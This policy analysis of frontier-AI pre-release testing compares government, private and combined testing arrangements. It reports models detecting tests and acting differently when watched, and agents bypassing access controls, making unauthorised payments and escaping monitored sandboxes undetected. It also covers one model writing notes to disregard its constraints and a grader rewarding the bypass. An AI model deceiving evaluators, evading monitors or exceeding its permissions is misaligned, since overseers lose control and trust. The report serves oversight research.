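New teams can use existing software instead of building all their own tools. In May 2024, AISI released Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests. A tester supplies a set of tasks, chooses how the model will attempt them and which tools it can use, and sets a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records what the model did. Another team can run the same test on a different model by changing little more than the model's name.

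AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a tool for searching transcripts, and optstop, which stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. This last tool is particularly useful to teams with little money for computing. In June 2026 AISI also published its working methods in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Beaumont says that governments, companies and academics around the world use the institute's tools, though he gives no numbers.

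Petri, a free tool Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work. A tester describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent discovering fraud at the company that uses it. One AI model plays the user and simulates the agent's tools, while the model under test responds. Another model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 of these descriptions. A small group could write that many in a few days, but holding the conversations by hand would take much longer.

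With these tools, a small team can repeat some published tests and check whether the original testers scored them properly. It can't repeat a test that used a helpful-only model, an unreleased checkpoint or AISI's private biology questions. A Petri result can also change when the team uses a different model as the judge, and a good score on a public test may only mean the model has seen the questions. So open tools are better for teaching people and checking methods than for deciding whether a new model is safe.

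### How Britain certified its penetration testers

Britain faced a similar shortage in computer security. Government departments wanted outsiders to try to break into their networks, but they had no easy way to tell a skilled tester from a fraud, and some of the networks held secrets. Officials and companies built a market in several steps:

1. GCHQ's information-security arm created CHECK, a scheme that approved private companies to test government systems. The National Cyber Security Centre now runs it.
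2. Testers had to pass practical exams and obtain security clearance. A qualified team leader had to run each test, while less experienced members worked under supervision and could later qualify as leaders.
3. Public bodies that joined a shared government network had to have their systems tested every year, so approved companies could count on regular work.
4. In 2006, testing companies set up CREST, a non-profit that inspects companies' working methods and examines individual testers. CHECK came to accept industry exams, including CREST's, in place of the government's own.
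5. Other buyers adopted the same credentials. In 2014, for example, the Bank of England worked with CREST on CBEST, a scheme for simulated attacks on financial firms.

The regular work mattered as much as the exams. Companies could afford to hire beginners and train them on real tests because they expected more contracts the following year.

AI testing would be harder to organise this way. A trainee penetration tester can legally attack her own copy of the software her future clients use, but a trainee red teamer can't download GPT-6 Astra and may lose her account if she attacks the public version. Examiners would also need new models and new questions several times a year. Many weaknesses in ordinary networks, such as bad passwords and missing updates, have changed little in twenty years, but a jailbreak that works in January may not work by June.

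Accreditation also doesn't remove the need for skilled government staff. FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for federal use, relies on private assessors to test the services. Its central office still built up such a large backlog of reviews that it assigned nearly all its staff to clearing the backlog (FedRAMP, 2025). If a regulator has to read every report on a frontier model within 30 days, it will need people who can spot a weak test.

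### Steady work and practice

The publicly funded routes can begin without a law requiring tests. AISI grew to its present size while testing was voluntary, and federal research centres could start under existing contracts. But their funding is less secure than that of a body with legal duties. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise money for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), though Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

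Accreditation depends much more on a legal mandate, because few companies will pay to train and certify staff for work that developers can cancel. But a mandate limited to new frontier models would create little work. Suppose six developers each release four such models a year, and each release needs three teams of six people for four weeks. That comes to 1,728 person-weeks, enough for about 39 full-time testers working 44 weeks a year.

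The work would also come in bursts. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026, and testing them all at once would have required 54 people. A market this small could support a few specialist firms, but it could hardly support an examination system like CREST's. A law that also required yearly audits or tests of products built on frontier models would keep more people employed between releases.

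Mandatory pre-release testing also wouldn't give beginners anywhere to practise, because developers would want experienced people in the weeks before a launch. Fellowships, university groups and free tools all depend on researcher access to give beginners that practice. A safe harbour would at least let trainees attack public models without losing their accounts.

Developers could go further and let vetted trainees use helpful-only versions of older models. The added risk of hacking might be small once a model was about a year old, because by then anyone could probably download an open-weight model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. Trainees would learn how to draw out a model's full ability before they had to do it on a new model in only a few weeks.

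## What can a test before release not show, and what does making it compulsory add?

Even skilled testers with deep access see a model for only a few weeks, in situations they have set up themselves. This limits what both government teams and independent researchers can learn. A law can't remove those limits, but it can decide which models are tested, how long testers get, and what happens if they find something.

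### When a model suspects a test

A test is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and evaluation awareness makes this doubtful. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. This figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026).

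A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 concluded it was in a test that often, or that suspicion made it behave better. The figure also means little without a matching one for real use. If the model raised the possibility just as often when working for customers, doing so would not help it tell tests from real use.

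But testers can't assume that the model believed their scenario was real. In 1,000 runs, there would be only about 40 in which it never questioned this. If it misbehaved 5% of the time when it suspected nothing, there would still be about a 13% chance that it behaved well in all 40. The model may also have had suspicions that it didn't write down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In a future model, the 96% could fall simply because the model no longer needs to write the thought down.

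*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score. In a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real one, the test had the higher score between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each closed family did best, and later models are probably better still.

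Those models still made mistakes, which helps testers, because a model that behaved well only when it detected a test would sometimes fail to detect one and misbehave during it.

Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned openly about being in a test, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. This suggests that the tests had made the models look safer than they would be in use. Awareness can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks a scenario is fake may see no harm in attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned this way in AISI's July incident, although the people involved were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is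 in a simulation.

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internals, found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a specific choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objected that the company had barely estimated how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The 43% and AISI's 96% don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests and measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

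Awareness of being tested does less damage to tests of ability. A model can't fake a working exploit, so if it produces one without cheating, it has the skill whether or not it detected the test. A failure is harder to interpret because it could be deliberate.

### Harm before release

OpenAI started a public list of its AI agents' misbehaviour after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The list had 19 cases by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to notice or disclose them.

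In one case in June, an internal model tried to get data from a government website, which blocked its request. The model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds, although its written reasoning had included doubts about whether this was ethical. An automated grading model marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training may have rewarded the model for getting around the controls.

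In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment. This happened on 26 June, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI didn't discover the incident until September, so an outside examiner who had asked for every known incident before the public launch in July would not have heard about it.

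Some of these models may never reach the public. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes an unreleased research model that wrote jailbreak-like instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. If a law required testing only before release, a company could use such a model internally indefinitely without having to get it tested.

Testing before internal use would catch some of these problems. It would come too late to prevent harm during training, so developers have to do that by containing and monitoring the model. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.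 The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has separate protections for research, internal use and release.

Containment may become harder, though. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

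### Changes after release

A developer that updates its model every six weeks will release eight new versions in the year after the release of the one the testers saw. Small updates can matter, as AISI found when a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better on AISI's cyber ranges. Updates can also make a model safer, as when Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5.

New tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous. A chatbot that can order laboratory supplies poses more risk than one that can only describe how to order them, even if both run on the same weights. Users also learn to get more out of a model. AISI's testers did so with one model in two weeks, and thousands of users have far longer.

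A law could require a new test after certain changes, but it would have to say which ones. Testers couldn't keep up if every update counted, but if only new models did, a developer could add tools to an old model for years without another test. Testing on a fixed schedule as well as after major changes would reduce both problems, though a dangerous update could still go unexamined for months.

A flaw found after release matters more when people have downloaded the model's weights. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent within a day because it ran only on the company's own computers, but no developer can recall downloaded weights. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, which the White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out.

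### What a pass means

A pass means that the testers found nothing serious with the access and time they had. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the model was to have a serious flaw and how likely the testers were to find it.

Suppose a flaw has a 50% chance of existing, and a team finds such flaws 60% of the time. The chance that the flaw exists and the team misses it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The chance that there is no flaw is 50%, so the total chance of a clean report is 70%. After a clean report, the chance that the flaw exists is therefore 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. If the team finds such flaws only 20% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only from 50% to 44%.

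For jailbreaks, the starting probability should be much higher, because AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025. If the chance that one exists is 95%, a clean report from the better team lowers it only to about 88%, so the testers would probably have missed one.

Nobody publishes a team's chance of finding a flaw, so readers have to judge it from the conditions of the test, which they can't learn from a bare statement that the test took place. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) set out the conditions of a METR review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight and said they had based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and METR did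 not change its conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms for future work.

Testers may also be unable to reach a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested that the results were not reliable. If the law required a verdict before launch, the release of such a model might be delayed indefinitely, or the testers might feel pressure to pass it.

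### What a legal duty would change

Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can refuse a test, shorten it, or schedule it too late for the results to affect the launch. In a letter on 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals asked the Senate's leaders for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). ARI, which published the letter, is one of the signatories. Another, FAR.AI, could gain testing business from such a law.

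Companies can answer that they already cooperate. In the week of the June executive order, OpenAI said it would comply (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026). In November it also brought in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment for this work and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessments could be more thorough than a brief compulsory test, but this is a pilot that OpenAI could end and that does not bind its competitors.

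Competition gives companies a reason to skip tests even when they would all be better off if they all tested. Suppose a month's head start would gain either of two companies $200 million at the other's expense. A test costs $5 million and delays the launch by a month. Each untested launch costs both companies an expected $25 million in accidents and lost trust.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
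|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Loses $5 million | Loses $230 million |
| Company skips the test | Gains $175 million | Loses $50 million |

Suppose two rival companies are each deciding whether to test a model before release. In this invented example, each company earns more by skipping the test, whatever the other does. But if both skip, each loses $50 million, compared with $5 million if both test. A law that binds both companies removes the head start that one could gain by skipping. Real companies do volunteer for tests, partly because customers and governments notice when they don't. They are probably most tempted to skip when two of them are about to launch similar models.

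A duty to test doesn't by itself stop a dangerous release, and the letter to the Senate does not mention a power to delay one. AISI's worrying result on GPT-6 Astra was published 25 days after the launch. Developers have fixed many flaws voluntarily, but a company has much less reason to act on a finding it disputes or one that would take months to fix. A power to delay would matter most in those cases.

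Officials with the power to block a release would need to know which findings justify using it. A law that banned release whenever testers found a universal jailbreak would have stopped every system AISI tested up to December 2025. A more workable rule might depend on how much the model helps an attacker beyond what is already available, though testers would often disagree about how much that is.

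### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

The bargaining over Trump's June order included how long the government could test a model. The May draft would have given it up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), and the signed order allows 30. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry" because the rest of the order had hardly changed. He added that people still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

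Under the order, the 30-day window ends when trusted partners get the model, which can be before the public launch. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as access before public release.

In 14 days, testers could run their existing tests and would often find only obvious problems. AISI's work on one model's instructions and tools would have used up all 14 days. The EU's Code of Practice considers about 30 days enough for most evaluations. In 90 days, testers could also design new tests, repeat surprising results and check the developer's fixes, although the model might change in the meantime.

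A longer testing window leaves defenders less time with a closed model before an open-weight model catches up and anyone can use the same abilities to attack. The open-weight models that AISI tested in July 2026 trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The table is based on the assumption that those months start when the closed model is ready, and that the government uses its full window before partners get access.

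| Window | Share of a four-month lag | Share of a seven-month lag | Time left for partners to fix flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 74% | 42% | About 1 to 4 months |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% | About 3 to 6 months |
| 14 days | 11% | 7% | About 3.5 to 6.5 months |

A 30-day window looks like a reasonable compromise on these figures. Extending the window from 14 to 30 days delays partners by about two weeks and gives testers time for a proper evaluation. Extending it to 90 would delay partners by another two months, which could be most of the time they had. If the lag shrank to three months, they would have almost none left. The government could avoid much of this delay by letting a few partners start work during testing, but they would be using the model before anyone outside the company had finished measuring its dangers.

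The same lag matters for foreign competition because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A 30-day hold would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the closed models' lead in cyber ability. That loss is real, but it doesn't grow with every release, because a company that keeps building its next model during the review stays about a month behind where it would have been. Chinese developers also have to file with a regulator before opening many services to the public. If they train their models partly on American models' answers, holding back an American model would slow them too.

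A time limit helps developers only if the testers are ready. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests because of the July incident. If British law had required those tests before every launch, either Astra would have had to wait or the law would have needed an exception. Letting developers launch once a deadline had passed would prevent long delays, but some models would be released without a full test.

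### Large companies, thresholds and false assurance

Compulsory testing could strengthen the largest companies. A $2 million evaluation, which is within the range Liu estimated for federal research centres, would cost 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million but 20% for one with $10 million. Large developers also have lawyers, safety staff and long relationships with the testers, so they would probably get through the process faster.

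A law can exempt small companies, as California's does from its heavier duties, or the government can pay for the tests. Training a frontier model costs far more than evaluating one, so a company that can train one can usually afford the test. But an exemption based on revenue could cover a well-funded start-up that builds a dangerous model before it earns much money. Such a company should still have to be tested, with the government paying if necessary.

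It is also hard to define which models need testing. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported in late July 2026, days before the framework was due, that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. Tested ability is a better guide, but using it means testing a model before anyone knows whether the law requires a test. The answer can also change as testers learn more. OpenAI first thought that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber ability, and only after further evaluations concluded that it did.

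A law could use computing power to decide which models get a brief screening, and the results of that screening to decide which get a full test. It would screen some harmless models unnecessarily and could still miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power. Missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, because the model could help someone attack a hospital, whereas an unnecessary screening wastes a few days.

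A compulsory test could make people too confident in the models that pass. A company might advertise that its model passed, and its customers might then take fewer precautions. A court might also be more lenient with the company after an accident. The risk is greater when the government runs the test, because people tend to read official approval as a guarantee.

Without an outside test, customers would have only the company's own assurances, which are usually less reliable. The law could require every published result to state who did the testing, what access they had, how long they took and what they left out. METR's review of Anthropic's report already gave some of these details. The law could also prevent developers from using a pass as a defence if the model later causes harm, so they would still have a reason to look for flaws the testers missed.

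## Could the two models be combined, or licensed private testers do the work?

A government could divide testing between its own staff and outside researchers, or license private organisations to do most of it. The private option already has support in the United States, where two of the three main bills in Congress rely on private verifiers and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026.

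### What a licensed verifier would do

Under a licensing system, the government would decide how safe a model has to be, and each independent verification organisation would choose how to check. Suppose the rule is that a model must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. One verifier might compare how well people plan laboratory work with and without the model. Another might attack the model's filters and ask virologists to read any responses that got through. A government agency would examine the verifiers' work and could take away their licences.

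The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of licensed private regulators under the name "regulatory markets". *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) works through an example in which these regulators check whether commercial drones can withstand inputs designed to fool them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* names Dean Ball and Fathom as later supporters. Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

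Connecticut has gone furthest, enacting a law in spring 2026 that sets up a voluntary pilot in which the state can approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court without shielding it completely.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed plan for private auditing. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. A company might have excellent safeguards on its main chatbot while its staff use a more powerful model with none, or it might loosen a filter the week after the audit.

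The plan's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit justifies, while Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe the conditions for testing a model.

| Level | Time | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its written reasoning, filters that auditors can switch off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; anything the company conceals |
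| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff interviews | Careless practice; test results the company picked because they looked good | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, training data, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
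| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

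Little of this existed in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and their assessments were one-off and voluntary. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. With enough early investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

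METR's October 2026 review of another Anthropic report relied only on the company's own document, so it was no deeper than AAL-1. But OpenAI's November pilot of on-site assessments could come closer to AAL-2.

### The arguments for licensed verifiers

Brundage and colleagues, who support licensed private testing, doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists or adapt their tests quickly enough. Private firms can pay more and change their methods without waiting for new regulations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, which would license verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

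Using several verifiers also spreads power. In June 2026, one instruction from the White House stopped most of CAISI's public reporting. Officials would find it harder to silence five private verifiers, although they could still threaten the verifiers' licences.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* points out that an agency can also learn by comparing verifiers. If one verifier says a test is impractical and another runs it every month, the agency has good reason to doubt the first. An agency that depended on a single private regulator could not make this comparison.

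### Competition to be lenient

The main objection is that verifiers would compete for customers. The Institute for Law & AI warns that under most current proposals the developer would choose and pay its verifier, much as polluting factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal study of regulatory markets, likewise models private regulators competing to be chosen by AI companies.

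This competition can weaken standards even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model is borderline, and each of five verifiers has an independent 30% chance of judging it safe. A developer assigned one verifier at random has a 30% chance of passing, but if it can consult all five and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7^5).

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that private regulators can't compete by lowering quality, because they must show that they achieve the government's outcomes to keep their licences. That could work in banking, where an official can measure access to credit every year, but catastrophes are too rare to measure in this way. If careless verification raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, the chance of five years without one would only fall from 95% to 86%. An agency couldn't tell good verifiers from bad ones by waiting for disasters,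 so it would have to inspect their work.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) calls the problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. This new body could repeat an audit with the same access the original auditor had, and revoke a careless auditor's accreditation.

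Random assignment removes much of the pressure to be lenient, but also most of the competition that was supposed to make verifiers improve. Fathom, the idea's leading campaigner, partly concedes this. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification more naturally than mandatory verification, which Fathom wants for catastrophic risks. The market would be small anyway, with only about half a dozen frontier developers to serve.

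A small market might also be slow to form. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives would give the largest developers up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with capacity to take them on is licensed. If no suitable firm came forward, the duty to hire one would never begin. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits they couldn't afford.

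The Institute for Law & AI would replace this kind of licensing with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that judged a model too generously would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to be strict. Insurance could work well for ordinary accidents but is less convincing for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. A $500 billion claim would bankrupt it whether its judgment had been slightly or wildly wrong. Some insurers have already moved to exclude AI-related harms from their coverage.

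Licensed verifiers make the most sense if someone other than the developer assigns them and a capable government body checks their work. This arrangement already combines private and public testing.

### Dividing the work by risk

The staffing figures for the next three arrangements are rough and assume 24 new frontier models a year, four weeks of testing for each, and testers who work 44 weeks a year.

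The two models could be combined by having the government test for risks that require secret knowledge to assess, such as nuclear weapons and the most advanced hacking, while researchers test for fraud, privacy violations, bad medical advice and other social harms. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports the government's half of this division, arguing that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. Fathom draws a similar line, with verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for harms to people and property, but it would use licensed verifiers for both.

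If the government assigned eight testers to each model, it would need about 17 full-time testers, or 24 if three models launched on the same day. Researchers would cost the government little beyond grants and someone to read their reports.

The weakness of this split is that the same flaw can affect both sides' areas. A researcher testing whether a model will help with fraud might find a jailbreak that also works for biology, but she would have no authority to try it there and would need a quick way to pass it to the government team. Some dangers also don't clearly belong to either side. Mythos 5's deception of a software maintainer emerged during a hacking test, but a team interested only in hacking scores might not have investigated it.

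### Dividing it by stage

Another approach is to have a small group test the model before release and to widen access afterwards. Under the EU's Code of Practice, qualified evaluators test the model first, and more of them get free access once it is on the market.

OpenAI proposes a looser version. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Companies could still share them with outside researchers and red teamers before or during that review. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

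That last rule suits developers and makes the scheme depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could finish only 12 of 24 evaluations on time, developers could lawfully release half of the new models without a completed evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the blueprint for presenting its obligations as a list when they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. OpenAI does say compulsory evaluation should wait until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but doesn't specify how much is enough.

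A ten-person group for each model would require about 22 full-time testers. If the public then sent in 1,000 reports per model and each report took 15 minutes to read, reviewing them would take about four more people.

This division fails for open-weight models because developers can't recall them. With a closed model, a developer could admit 20 testers, then a few hundred, before opening access to everyone. This would limit how many users are exposed to a flaw the small group missed.

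### Dividing it by function

A government can also set the standard and check a sample of the work while others do most of the testing. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. Mingyan Liu's plan for the Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centres do the testing but not make the final decision. Anthropic would start with independent evaluators and let a government body supplement or replace them once that body was able to.

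Suppose private teams of six test every model, and a government team of the same size repeats a quarter of the tests. The private teams would need about 13 full-time testers. The government would need about three, plus perhaps ten people to write standards, issue licences and read reports. The government would need fewer staff this way, but the country would still need about as many skilled people, most of them working for private verifiers.

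Officials who mostly read other people's reports may lose the skill to judge them. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Independent verification is better than self-certification, but a regulator that can't test a model itself would still have to trust the verifiers' findings. Repeating a quarter of the tests should be enough for a small government team to maintain its skills.

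### An illustration: 30 days with one new model

The schedule below is an invented example that combines all three divisions. Eight government testers and a randomly assigned verifier with six staff work on the model for about four weeks. Twenty vetted researchers each spend a week on it through an API, and one official coordinates everyone. The agency vets the testers and agrees their contracts before day 1.

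| Days | Who does what | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The developer provides the finished model, a helpful-only version and its own test reports. The agency checks that everyone has the right version. | The government team and verifier receive the developer's reports. |
| 3–14 | The government team tests hacking, biological and nuclear abilities on the helpful-only version. The verifier attacks the complete product and repeats some of the developer's tests. The researchers look for fraud, privacy leaks and failures in less common languages. | The developer and agency hear of any serious finding within 24 hours. |
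| 15–23 | The developer repairs flaws. Testers investigate surprising results. | The government team and verifier exchange findings, except for classified details. |
| 24–28 | The verifier attacks the repairs. The government team checks whether they changed the model's abilities. Researchers retry their old attacks. | The agency and developer receive draft reports, and the developer can point out factual errors. |
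| 29–30 | The agency completes its assessment. | The developer's board receives the full unclassified report, and the public receives a summary. |

Before testing begins, the agency defines a serious finding as one that a second team can reproduce and that gives an attacker much more help than existing tools. One such finding can extend the period once, by up to 14 days.

Suppose that on day 10 the verifier finds a jailbreak that produces detailed answers about growing a dangerous virus. The verifier's staff can't tell whether the answers are right, so government biologists check them, reproduce the attack and confirm on day 12 that the finding is serious. The developer installs a new filter on day 20, but on day 25 the verifier gets past it with a variation of the attack. The agency extends the period to day 44.

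During the extension, the teams test only the repair and anything it might have affected. The developer retrains the filter by day 33. Attackers then try for 100 hours to break it without success, and the developer releases the model on day 44.

If the second repair had failed too, OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer release the model anyway but require it to publish the findings and its response. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency, possibly after going to court, could fine the developer or prohibit further releases until the developer corrected the problem.

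The public summary lists the test conditions, the number of serious findings, and whether the developer fixed each one. It leaves out working jailbreaks and classified results. Ninety days after release, the researchers can publish details of the flaws they found, unless the agency shows that a particular detail would still help an attacker. Meanwhile, anyone with a public account can test the released product under a safe harbour.

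The work takes about 80 person-weeks: 32 for the government team, 24 for the verifier, 20 for the researchers and 4 for the coordinator. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per employee per year, staff would cost roughly $640,000, excluding the cost of computing power. The extension adds 20 person-weeks, or about $160,000, if four government testers and the whole verifier team stay on. Running 24 such exercises a year would take about 44 full-time people, not counting extensions.

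The schedule leaves only 12 days for the first round of tests, so testers could miss abilities that take weeks to draw out. It also covers little of what the company does apart from the model itself, so yearly audits would still be useful. The developer could also change the model on day 45, so someone would have to check that the product on sale was the one the testers had approved.
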